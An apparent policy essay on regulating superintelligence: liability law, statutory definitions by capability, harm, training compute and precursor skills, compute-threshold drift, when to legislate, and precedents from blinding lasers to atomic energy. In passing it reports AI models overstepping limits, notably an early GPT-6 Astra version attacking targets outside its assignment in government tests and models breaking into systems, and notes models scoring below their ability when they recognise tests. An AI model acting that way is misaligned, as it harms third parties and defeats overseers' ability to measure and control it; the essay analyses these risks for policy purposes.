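A company that breaks its commitments may still be sued. The duty of care under negligence law can also protect people who never used the company's products. Hugging Face, for example, could argue that OpenAI should have contained its agents better. But courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses, and nobody has a claim after a near miss that causes no injury.

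In many product liability cases, victims need not prove carelessness, only that a product was defective and that the defect hurt them. American courts have not settled when software counts as a product, while a new EU directive expressly includes it for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. These rules concern products that a company supplies to others, so they fit a faulty medical chatbot much better than a model that escapes from its developer's laboratory.

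Computer-crime law applies to people who use AI to break into systems. Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting them, including under 18 U.S.C. 1030, the main federal hacking statute. A criminal who sent an AI agent to rob a bank would be easy to prosecute. The summer's incidents are harder because the statute generally requires a person to have acted intentionally or knowingly, and a court cannot convict a model. Prosecutors can charge an attempt before any damage occurs, but they still have to prove what a person intended.

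The prospect of lawsuits encourages companies to take precautions, and insurers may demand more. This can work well for harms that a company can afford to pay for. Anthropic's yearly revenue is many times the $1 billion of damage that counts as catastrophic in California. But, as Common Dreams argues, insurance, bonds and compensation funds all work only if someone can pay for the harm afterwards.

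Courts can sometimes order a company to stop before it causes harm, but the person asking for the order would normally have to show that serious harm was likely and imminent. For a superintelligence that nobody has built, that person would need evidence that even regulators lack, and would usually have no right to see the company's test results until the case was under way.

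## Whether a statute can define superintelligence before it exists

A law banning superintelligence must define it clearly enough for a developer to tell in advance which projects are illegal, and for a court to tell afterwards whether the developer carried one out. A judge would need that definition even if she had all of the company's test results. Misjudging what the law covers could bring severe penalties. The Standard reports that the prison terms in the Sanders and Casar bill can apply to merely reckless breaches, and in a release in Orlando Advocate, the sponsors threaten companies with a "corporate death penalty".

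A statute can define superintelligence too broadly, covering systems that are not superintelligent, or too narrowly, excluding some that are. A ban that covered today's chatbots would prohibit much of the AI industry, while one that covered only systems that had already escaped would come too late. Supporters and opponents of a ban disagree partly because they expect different errors.

Legislators have tried four kinds of test: how a system's abilities compare with people's, what harm it could do, how many operations were used to train it, and whether it has abilities that might lead to superintelligence. GPT-6 Astra is a useful model to try these tests on because Axios reported that OpenAI's president thought it might qualify as artificial general intelligence.

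### Comparing the system with people

Stan reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026) that the first summary by Sanders and Casar described AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", while their bill covers a system that exceeds human performance in most domains or tasks. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* reports that on the day of the summary, Sanders's office also described the banned systems as ones that "surpass human intelligence".

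These wordings can give opposite answers. Suppose someone lists 100 mental tasks, and a model does 60 of them at least as well as people, including 35 that it does better. Sixty tasks are arguably a broad range, so the summary would make the model illegal. But the model does better than people on only 35 tasks, which is not most of the list, so the bill would allow it. The result also depends on who writes the list, because counting programming as twenty tasks and nursing as one would give the same model a higher score.

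When the ban applies also depends on which people the model has to outperform. A model might know more contract law than the average adult but less than a good lawyer. If the standard is the average adult, current models may already exceed it in most subjects that schools test with written exams. They would have to improve much further before the ban applied if the standard were the best expert in each field.

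Astra's published results could support either side in court. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness, the software that feeds a model information and carries out its moves, and 99.9% in another harness that used features OpenAI had designed. The same model was therefore well behind people or level with them, depending on the harness. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra also scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics.

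A prosecutor could plausibly use these results to argue that Astra matches people across a broad range of tasks. The summary also covered systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level, and swapping the harness is an easy modification. The case would be much weaker under the bill's wording, because the prosecutor would have to show that Astra beats people in most domains, including some that puzzles and mathematics barely test, such as running a business or negotiating a treaty.

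Hawley's S. 2938 keeps the phrase "match or exceed" but applies it to "most domains or tasks" and adds two conditions. According to the U.S. Senate text, the system must also be able to work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, and have the potential to change its own functions in ways that could plausibly escape human control. A system qualifies if it meets all three conditions or could easily be modified to meet them. The added conditions reduce false positives, because a highly capable program that only answered questions would not qualify. But they would also exclude a system that outperformed people at everything and could not alter itself, even if people had no way to control it.

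A loose definition of artificial superintelligence matters less in S. 2938 than it would in a ban, because the bill does not make building it a crime. The Department of Energy would use the definition to study how close current systems are to superintelligence and to propose responses, which could include nationalisation. The bill's duties on developers depend instead on the number of computing operations used to train a system.

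No one can make these comparisons with people before training, when there is no system to test. A developer could test partly trained versions, but a version might already have crossed the threshold by the time it was tested.

### Asking what the system could do to a state

ControlAI's British draft defines a superintelligence by its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police, to the point of seriously damaging national security. This definition avoids the argument about average adults and experts.

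This wording describes the danger directly, but it doesn't require the system to be especially intelligent. Under the draft, any system that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify counts as AI. A specialised hacking program that could disable military and police networks might therefore legally count as a superintelligence, even if it could do nothing else. Supporters of the bill may welcome that result, since such a program would be dangerous, but the definition would then cover more than most people mean by superintelligence.

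The draft covers systems that "can" cause the damage, so a prosecutor need not wait until they do. Proving that a system has this ability would be difficult, because nobody would test it by letting it attack the army. The evidence would have to come from simulations and expert opinion. A developer might also argue that its system can't damage anything because it runs on isolated computers. If a court accepted this argument, even an extremely dangerous system would be legal until it escaped. Parliament could prevent that by telling courts to disregard any containment when they judge what a system can do.

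Sobel's amendment on shutting down data centres used a narrower definition. It covered AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", according to ControlAI, which said this could be the first definition of superintelligence in law. A system would have to meet all three conditions, so one that could compromise Britain's security without destabilising other countries would fall outside the definition.

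Sanders and Casar also made their description of harmful outcomes more precise. Their first summary covered systems able to disempower humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government. Their later release dropped "undermining", which helps because a program that wrote effective propaganda could arguably undermine a government without coming close to overthrowing it.

Astra would probably be legal under all these tests of harm. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes the AI Security Institute's trials of an early version with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on, although nobody had asked it to. This behaviour is alarming, but it is far from the ability to overcome a state's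 armed forces. Such tests of harm therefore produce few false positives among today's general-purpose models, but they may not give a clear result until a system is already very dangerous.

The British draft partly solves the timing problem by punishing attempts. A person commits an offence by intentionally engaging in activities "designed to develop" a superintelligence, whether or not they succeed. A prosecutor could use a company's plans and emails as evidence of intent, and many leading developers have said publicly that superintelligence is their goal. But a company could describe the same project as an advanced research assistant. Even honest use of the word "superintelligence" may prove little now that Trump applies it to all AI. A court would have to determine what the company expected its system to be able to do and compare that with the draft's definition.

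### Counting operations

The House version of the Sanders and Casar bill, H.R. 10538, generally defines an advanced AI system as one whose training took at least 10^25 operations, according to The Standard. This threshold determines which systems the bill would pause. In S. 2938, a threshold above 10^26 operations determines which developers must join the testing programme, but neither threshold defines superintelligence.

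A developer can calculate how many operations a training run will take before it starts. Suppose it has 20,000 chips that each perform up to 10^15 operations a second, and expects to use 40% of that capacity for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The run will take 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million operations, or about 6.2 × 10^25. The House bill would pause this run, but S. 2938 would not cover it. A court could later check the figure against the company's records. No test based on a system's abilities gives as clear an answer before training.

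But the number of operations is a poor guide to danger. In *Over 30 AI models have been trained at the scale of GPT-4*, the research group Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by mid-2025. None was a superintelligence, so the House threshold would have misclassified all of them if used as a definition. It is more defensible as a way to choose which models to examine more closely.

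Training Astra almost certainly took more than 10^25 operations, a level GPT-4 passed in 2023. It probably took more than 10^26, but newer models do not always take more training. Epoch AI estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* (2025) that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with fewer operations than GPT-4.5. OpenAI seldom publishes the number of operations used to train its leading models, so a regulator would have to require developers to report it.

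### How a compute threshold drifts

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so the models that fall below a fixed compute threshold become more capable every year. If the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of *r* each year, a system that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^26 / *r*^*t* after *t* years.

| Yearly reduction | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
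|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.6 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

After a little over two years at the threefold rate, a developer could build the same system without reaching even the House bill's threshold of 10^25. That would take about 15 months at the sixfold rate and almost four years at the 1.8-fold rate.

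Nobody knows the true rate precisely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. That is 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. A later paper led by Ho, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), found higher rates broadly consistent with earlier work, so sixfold is possible.

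The rate may also differ between small and large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that some of the most important improvements help large models much more than small ones. If so, small models may become dangerous more slowly than the table suggests. The 2024 estimate is also based on how well models predict text, which may improve at a different rate from their ability to hack or do research.

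The House bill deals with drift by having the proposed secretary of artificial intelligence adjust the threshold every year. To keep up with a threefold annual reduction, the secretary would have to lower it from 10^25 to 3.7 × 10^23 within three years, roughly the amount of compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Many universities and small companies could exceed that threshold as chips became cheaper, and most of their models would be harmless. The secretary could leave the threshold high to spare them, but it would then miss some dangerous models.

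Yearly changes to the threshold also make planning harder. A training run of 8 × 10^24 operations might be exempt when a company reserves its chips but subject to the law by the time the run finishes. Congress could protect the company by applying the threshold in force on the day training starts.

S. 2938 gives the official much less freedom. The Secretary of Energy may propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it takes effect only once a joint resolution approving it becomes law. Developers would know that no agency could widen the rule on its own. But the president could veto the resolution, so an outdated threshold might stay in force for years.

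Even a perfectly adjusted threshold would leave out the computing power a company uses after training. Suppose a model performs 2 × 10^11 operations for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. A 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10^14 operations. If the model first works through a million tokens of intermediate steps, the answer takes about 2 × 10^17, a thousand times as many, and may be much better. The number of training operations stays the same, so the law would treat the model as before.

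California's SB 53 closes part of this gap by counting the computing operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its total, but it does not count those a model uses to answer users. If a legislature counted those too, a popular chatbot would cross the threshold just by having many users.

### Looking for precursors

A precursor test is based on whether a model or project has features that could lead to superintelligence. Roll Call reports that one precursor in the American bill is the capacity to deceive people. Read literally, this precursor would cover almost every chatbot, because chatbots can write convincing lies. Another precursor is a system's ability to change its own functions. Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary treats this ability as a warning sign to watch for, which suggests a less drastic rule.

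The British draft is more detailed, but it could produce false positives. One of its precursor skills is the ability to "independently obtain, control or direct financial assets" on a scale that could pay for staff or infrastructure. An automated trading program at a hedge fund might fit that description. A programmer who deliberately made the fund's software much more profitable could be committing the same crime as someone who deliberately made a model better at hacking. This result is presumably unintended, and an exemption for narrow software would remove most of the problem.

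Automated AI research is a more promising precursor because an inspector could look for it before a more capable successor exists. The British draft's ban covers activities such as choosing hypotheses, designing experiments, generating training data and designing AI chips, unless a person specifies or approves the aims and methods before each material stage. A researcher who asked a model for five ideas and chose one to test would be within the law.

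A company might try to comply by having someone approve hundreds of experiments without reading them. The draft rules this out for precursor skills, where "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement does not count, but it has no such wording for research. The research definition also mistakenly refers to itself instead of the list of activities. Parliament could easily correct both problems.

Astra would meet some precursor tests, but probably not those for automated research. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* places the model at the company's "Critical" level for hacking, so it very likely has the cyberattack skill described in the British draft. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it has built an automated research intern that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days, while people still set the research priorities. If people also approve the methods at each stage, this work would be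 legal under the draft.

Precursor tests give earlier warning than other tests based on what AI can do, because officials can apply them to today's models and laboratories. But they depend on a theory of how someone would build a superintelligence. If that theory is wrong, they will restrict harmless work and miss the dangerous project. The British draft lets the Secretary of State, a senior minister, add new skills and research goals with Parliament's approval, but someone would first have to recognise them as precursors.

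### Predicting and measuring capability

A test based on capability would be easier to obey if developers could predict what a model would be able to do. They can predict some things well. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI forecast how accurately GPT-4 would predict text by extrapolating from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most one thousandth of the computing power.

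Specific abilities are often harder to forecast than skill at predicting text. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) traces part of the difficulty to multiple-choice tests. A larger model may become more confident in both the right answer and one particular wrong answer, so its score does not rise as smoothly as its skill at predicting text. A developer therefore can't infer from how well a model will predict text whether it will be able to plan a cyberattack.

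Progress can also be too fast for a legislature. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, reached 30% in July, and Astra reached 62.7% in September in the standard harness. A legal limit of 50% set in March would have looked remote, but Astra would have passed it within six months.

Developers can measure a finished model directly, but a test score is weaker evidence than it looks. Tests contain mistakes. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath to deal with errors in 42% of its problems, and a defendant could fairly have challenged a charge based on the old version. Models may also score below their ability, either because the testers failed to draw it out fully or because the models recognised the test. A low score therefore cannot prove that a model is unable to do more.

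This could be unfair to developers, because someone might find a better harness a year after a model's release and show that the model had been over the legal limit all along. The British draft handles this sensibly for precursor skills. Whether an improvement was material depends on the evidence "reasonably available at the relevant time", and the Secretary of State can prescribe tests whose results count as evidence but are not conclusive. A developer that tested carefully would have a good defence, but its model might still be dangerous, so a regulator would need a way to withdraw the model without treating the developer as a criminal.

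### Letting an agency fill in the details

Supporters of a ban can reply that legislatures often pass laws with open-ended wording. The US Clean Air Act, for example, requires the Environmental Protection Agency to set air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health". The statute does not specify that level, so the agency studies the evidence and sets numerical limits, such as 70 parts per billion for ozone, that factories and state governments can plan around. An AI department could likewise turn "exceeds human performance across most domains" into a list of domains, a human comparison group and a set of approved tests.

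Letting an agency set the test would remove much of the vagueness and make the definition easier to update, since an agency can replace a faulty test faster than Congress can amend a statute. But while the Environmental Protection Agency can measure ozone and study people who have breathed it, an AI department would be setting limits for a system that nobody has observed, so its precise numbers could still be wrong. The department would also have great power over the industry, because changing the threshold for "most" from 51% of domains to 80% could legalise or outlaw a company's main product.

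Open-ended wording is harder to justify when the penalty is prison, partly because American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague. Congress could reduce this problem by punishing only violations that a developer can check for, such as running a paused training project or letting AI choose its own research aims without approval. The department would then use the broad definition of superintelligence as a guide when writing the rules or ordering a company to stop.

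Congress could also let a developer ask in advance whether a planned project is legal, and make the answer binding. Executive Order 14409 already lets developers ask whether an unfinished model counts as a covered frontier model. An agency could answer questions about compute or research methods fairly reliably. If a company asked whether its next model would be a superintelligence, the agency would have to rely on the same uncertain forecasts as the company.

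## Whether to legislate early, and what past advance laws achieved

If lawmakers wait until those forecasts improve, they face a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his summary of this stage: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time people discover the harm, businesses and customers depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

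Croy (1996) explains Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how manufacturers designed cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. Today the pollution is well known, but change is harder because whole cities depend on cars. Superintelligence is at a similarly early stage because nobody uses it yet, although the companies trying to build it already have powerful investors.

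Collingridge thought it was hopeless to predict the effects of a new technology, so he advised governments to prefer decisions that let people discover a mistake quickly and undo it at little cost. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, add that he wanted societies to keep several technical options open, and that many small units leave more options than a few large ones. Frontier AI is developing in the opposite way, with a handful of developers and enormous data centres.

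His advice favours acting early against superintelligence, because a permanent loss of control would be the hardest mistake to correct. But a statute can also be hard to undo. If Congress passed the permanent ban that Sanders and Casar propose, 41 senators or one president could later obstruct its repeal.

Croy mainly objects that flexibility costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. Lawmakers therefore have to estimate the risks, however roughly.

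### An illustrative decision

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm and that a law would cut its probability from 10% to 4%. Passing the law now instead of later would delay benefits, a loss of 20 units. If the legislature waits, there is a 50% chance that warning signs will appear in time for it to pass the same law with the same effect.

Acting now has an expected loss of 60 units, with 40 from the remaining risk and 20 from the delay. Waiting has a loss of 40 units if the warning comes in time and 100 if it does not, which averages 70 if the two are equally likely. The legislature should therefore act now, but waiting would be better if the chance of a timely warning were above two-thirds.

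| Chance of a timely warning | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of acting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88 | 60 | Act now |
| 50% | 70 | 60 | Act now |
| 67% | 60 | 60 | Equal |
| 80% | 52 | 60 | Wait |

In general, acting now is better when (1 − *w*) × (*p* − *q*) × *L* is greater than *D*. Here *w* is the chance of a timely warning, *p* and *q* are the probabilities of catastrophe without the law and with it, *L* is the harm, and *D* is the cost of delay. The two probabilities affect the choice only through the gap between them. If they were 30% and 24%, the legislature would face far more danger but should make the same choice. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely could therefore oppose an early law that would barely reduce the risk.

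*L* is larger if the damage is irreversible. If people could repair most of the damage, so that a catastrophe cost only 300 units, acting now would cost 32 units and waiting would cost 21. *D* is larger if the law is hard to repeal. If Congress would probably leave an unnecessary law in place for years, and this raised the expected cost of delay to 40 units, acting now would cost 80 units and waiting would cost 70.

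A warning is only timely if the legislature responds to it. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became public in July 2026, and by early December neither Congress nor the British Parliament had passed a law in response. This is a reason to set *w* lower than the chance that a warning sign appears.

### Powers that wait for a trigger

A legislature could also pass a law now whose strictest powers take effect only after a specified event, or trigger. For example, developers might at first only have to disclose information, but need prior approval for large training runs once an agency confirmed that a company's models were choosing their own research aims. Lawmakers would settle the powers, penalties and appeals in advance, so in an emergency officials would only have to establish whether the trigger had occurred.

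In the example above, suppose passing such a law and staffing the agency costs 2 units and raises the chance of responding in time from 50% to 80%. The expected cost falls to 54 units, which is less than the expected cost of either acting fully now or waiting.

That improvement depends on the choice of trigger. A compute threshold would become outdated, and a test of a model's abilities could miss the danger. If an official had to declare that the trigger had occurred, a president who disliked the law could appoint someone who would never declare it. Congress could guard against this by making the powers start on a fixed date unless the agency published evidence that they were unnecessary. A company would usually see the trigger first, inside its own laboratory, so the law would need to require the company to report it.

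Dormant powers are useful only if a government has people who can exercise them. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare for it, because institutions take a long time to build and a government that waits for certainty may run out of time. They recommend reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, secure information exchanges with allies, definitions that officials can update quickly, and the capacity to test models before release. They say the burden on companies would be negligible and taxpayers would bear the cost.

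That seems optimistic, since their list includes mandatory testing. Their case also assumes that the benefits of very powerful AI will probably outweigh its risks, which supporters of a ban deny, though they too would need inspectors to enforce one. The larger weakness is that expertise does not give an agency legal authority. If Congress built up an agency without giving it dormant powers, a bill granting those powers would still need 60 votes in the Senate when the danger appeared.

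In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson likewise concludes that controls adopted under deep uncertainty must be easy to tighten, loosen or redirect. He proposes giving bodies with technical expertise some authority to decide what the rules cover, and concedes that this would shift power from elected lawmakers to experts.

### How far apart the forecasts are

The value of acting early also depends on how much time is left, and forecasters disagree by decades. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI system building its own successor without human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (2026). On 26 July, the forecasting site Metaculus showed forecast dates of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for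 the "first general AI system".

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records.

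None of these forecasts is for superintelligence, and they disagree partly because their definitions differ. The institute set a demanding standard, an AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Legislation can easily take longer than the shortest forecasts allow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models until August 2026. If the new Congress started in January 2027 and took as long, its law would become enforceable around May 2032. That would be more than three years after the period Clark described, five months before Metaculus's later date and about 15 years before the superforecasters' date. California took just under two years from introducing SB 1047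 to SB 53 taking effect, but even at that pace, a law from Congress would not take effect until late 2028.

A legislature that waits to see which forecasts are right will probably act too late if the short ones are. If the long ones are right, detailed technical rules written in 2027 will be badly out of date by the time they matter. Dormant powers with definitions that an agency can update would be useful in both cases. Even 2047 is not a safe deadline for lawmakers, because a median date leaves an even chance of an earlier arrival.

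### The 1995 ban on blinding lasers

Governments have sometimes restricted a technology before anyone used it widely. They adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons on 13 October 1995, and it took effect on 30 July 1998. It prohibits the use in war of lasers "specifically designed, as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions", to blind people permanently, and bars countries from transferring them to anyone else. In a statement included in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), the Red Cross called it the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that no army had yet deployed on the battlefield.

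Negotiators agreed to ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, when the weapons were nearly ready for sale. Sweden had first proposed a ban in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Doswald-Beck (1996), who worked on the protocol for the Red Cross, writes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that most governments still regarded such weapons as science fiction in 1986. In spring 1995, the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser for injuring enemy soldiers' eyes, while the US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser. The prospect of imminent sales ended much of the indifference. The United States dropped its opposition that September, and negotiators finished the text in less than three weeks.

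During the conference, the Pentagon cancelled the rifle-mounted laser. Human Rights Watch's 2015 paper *Precedent for Preemption* says that nobody has produced blinding lasers or used them in war, and that the stigma of a ban may have helped. The claim about production and use is probably too strong, because Norinco reportedly made about 22 of its lasers before stopping in 2000, and American officials have since alleged that some armed forces may have used such devices.

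Armies gave up little by complying with the ban on blinding lasers. They kept the lasers they used to measure distances and guide weapons. A blinding laser would have cost about as much as an ordinary rifle, so rich countries expected their enemies to have them soon too. The negotiators also did not ban production, partly because checking compliance would have required intrusive inspections.

Superintelligence would be worth far more to its owner than blinding lasers, and a rule that applied only to its use would come too late. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that autonomous weapons also differ from blinding lasers, because they are a broad class and could transform warfare. It concludes that a ban on them is more urgent. That may be right, but the same difference makes governments less willing to agree to one.

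### Britain's 2001 ban on human cloning

Britain banned reproductive cloning less than three weeks after a court found a gap in its embryo law. On 15 November 2001 the High Court ruled that the law did not cover embryos made by cell nuclear replacement, the technique that produced Dolly the sheep. The regulator had expected to prevent cloning by refusing licences, but the ruling meant it had no power to do so. Spiked's *Phoney debate about cloning* (2001) describes fears that the Italian doctor Severino Antinori would come to Britain to implant cloned embryos. The government introduced a bill on 22 November, and it became law on 4 December.

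The *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* made it a crime, with a maximum sentence of 10 years, to place in a woman an embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation". Nobody was known to have cloned a person then, and nobody has credibly shown that they have since. In 2003 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the law before the Act had already covered cloned embryos. Parliament had passed the Act in a hurry but was able to correct it later. In 2009 a new law replaced it with a list of the embryos that doctors may implant, which ministers can extend to prevent serious mitochondrial disease.

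The ban was easy to obey because it covered one physical act that only skilled people in a clinic could perform, and few patients wanted it. It also still allowed cloning for stem-cell research. Parson describes both cloning and AI as weakly defined technologies, and notes that research has easily bypassed clumsier attempts to ban cloning. The British drafters avoided that problem by describing what a doctor must not do. A statute could similarly forbid a developer to let AI choose its own research aims, but no single act creates a superintelligence.

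### The recombinant DNA pause

Biologists learned to join DNA from different species in the early 1970s. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg published a letter in *Science* asking scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975 about 140 scientists and others met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with safeguards matched to the risk, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait.

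In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, issued guidelines for genetic engineering research. They set four levels of laboratory containment and prohibited some experiments, including the deliberate release of modified organisms. The guidelines bound only institutions that received NIH money, which could lose their grants for disobeying. Private companies could ignore them, except in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which made them binding on everyone in the city in 1977. The NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978 as evidence of safety accumulated, and the first genetically engineered medicine, human insulin, reached American patients in the early 1980s.

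This is close to what Collingridge recommended, because an agency could loosen the rules without a new statute. Parson attributes the good result to the strong controls available. Officials knew little about the risk, but they controlled the funding, and the researchers were a small group who knew one another. He adds that the assessment may have been so uncertain that the scientists were just lucky.

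Frontier AI also has few leading developers, and they know one another well. But private investors pay for most of their work, so a government cannot restrain them by withholding grants. A company that pauses now may lose billions of dollars in sales, whereas the Asilomar scientists mostly risked losing a discovery to a rival.

### Atomic energy in 1946 and 1954

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is the strictest of these precedents. President Harry Truman signed it on 1 August 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima but more than five years before a reactor first generated electricity, so it was early only for nuclear power. The act prohibited private ownership of fissionable material, such as plutonium, and of the plants that made it. A new Atomic Energy Commission took control of both.

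When the commission judged that a civilian use had become practical, the Act also required it to report on the likely social, economic and international effects. The commission could not license that use until Congress had been in session for 90 days after receiving the report. This would have given Congress time to legislate before an industry grew up.

In 1954 Congress replaced much of the government monopoly with a licensing system that let private companies build and run reactors if they obtained permits and protected public health and safety. The early prohibition had lasted eight years, which is some evidence against the fear that such laws can never be loosened. However, both the president and industry wanted this change.

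No private company built a bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. The civilian safety record is good. Parson notes that the United States has had one large commercial reactor failure, at Three Mile Island in 1979, with a projected death toll of zero. He attributes the record to backup systems, a small number of facilities, competent operators and wide agreement that strict control was necessary. Large AI data centres are also few and conspicuous, but a model's weights, unlike a reactor, can be stolen and copied onto other machines.

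### How far the comparison goes

Four conditions made these laws easier to obey, and superintelligence clearly meets only one of them.

| Technology | Narrow object | Visible inputs | Weak commercial demand | Few actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Yes | Partly; governments could see sales but not secret production | Yes | Yes, in 1995 |
| Human cloning | Yes | Yes; it needed clinics and patients | Yes | Yes |
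| Recombinant DNA | Fairly | Yes, where researchers needed grants | At first | Yes, at first |
| Atomic energy | Yes | Yes; it needed uranium and large plants | In 1946, but military demand was strong | Yes |
| Superintelligence | No | Partly; chips and data centres are visible, but methods are not | No | Yes, for now |

Atomic energy is the only precedent where a government badly wanted the technology from the start, and the 1946 Act let that government keep developing it. ControlAI's draft bill would not let the British government do the same. None of the four precedents shows a government giving up a technology it expected to be decisive.

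The laws may also deserve less credit than they get. The United States never passed a federal ban on reproductive cloning, and nobody is known to have cloned a person there either. Cloning often failed in animals and few people wanted to try it on humans, so Britain might have had the same result without its Act.

Successful precedents are also easier to remember than failures. In 1899, four years before the Wright brothers flew, governments meeting in The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons or by similar new methods. It lapsed, and several major powers refused to join when others renewed it in 1907. Aircraft then bombed cities in the First World War. The expiry date made the ban easy to correct, but it also let countries leave just as aircraft were becoming useful. More recently, in a 2015 paper, Human Rights Watch called for negotiations that would produce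 a treaty on autonomous weapons within one or two years of starting, but governments were still discussing the subject a decade later.

Even a law that prevents accidents can do harm by suppressing a useful technology. Critics of nuclear licensing point out that American regulators approved no new reactor construction between 1979 and 2011. Licensing was only part of the reason. Utilities had largely stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island, because growth in electricity demand had slowed and borrowing had become expensive. Parson himself acknowledges that the nuclear system may be too cautious.

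He also cites an estimate that pollution from American coal plants killed 13,200 people in 2010. Experts projected about 4,000 deaths over many years from the Chernobyl disaster. If excessive caution about reactors kept even a tenth of that coal power running, and deaths were proportional to the power generated, that caution caused about 1,300 deaths that year. People would rarely blame a regulator for those deaths, but they would certainly blame it for a meltdown. An AI licensing authority would have the same incentive to refuse too often, so a statute could require it to publish an estimate of the harm caused by each long delay.

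## Whether governments have the legal power

The Atomic Energy Commission could control reactors because Congress gave it that power by statute. No American statute does the same for AI. What the US government can do therefore depends on what the Constitution allows Congress to enact and what existing statutes allow the president and federal agencies to do.

LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that existing statutes could not support a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models, though they could support parts of one.

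### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. President Joe Biden used it in October 2023 to order developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations, how they protected the weights, and what their safety tests had found. The imaginary company would have had to report its planned run of 5 × 10^26 operations but would not have needed permission. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

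Biden's rule rested on section 705 of the Act, which lets the president collect information. Agencies had mostly used this power for one-off surveys of an industry, so LawAI considered a permanent reporting duty unusual. However, it found the public arguments against the rule weak. The Mercatus Center argues that parts of Biden's order went beyond the Act. The Center for American Progress's *The White House Chapter* takes a broader view of what a president could do about AI under this and other existing laws. A future president could probably bring back the reporting rule but should expect a lawsuit.

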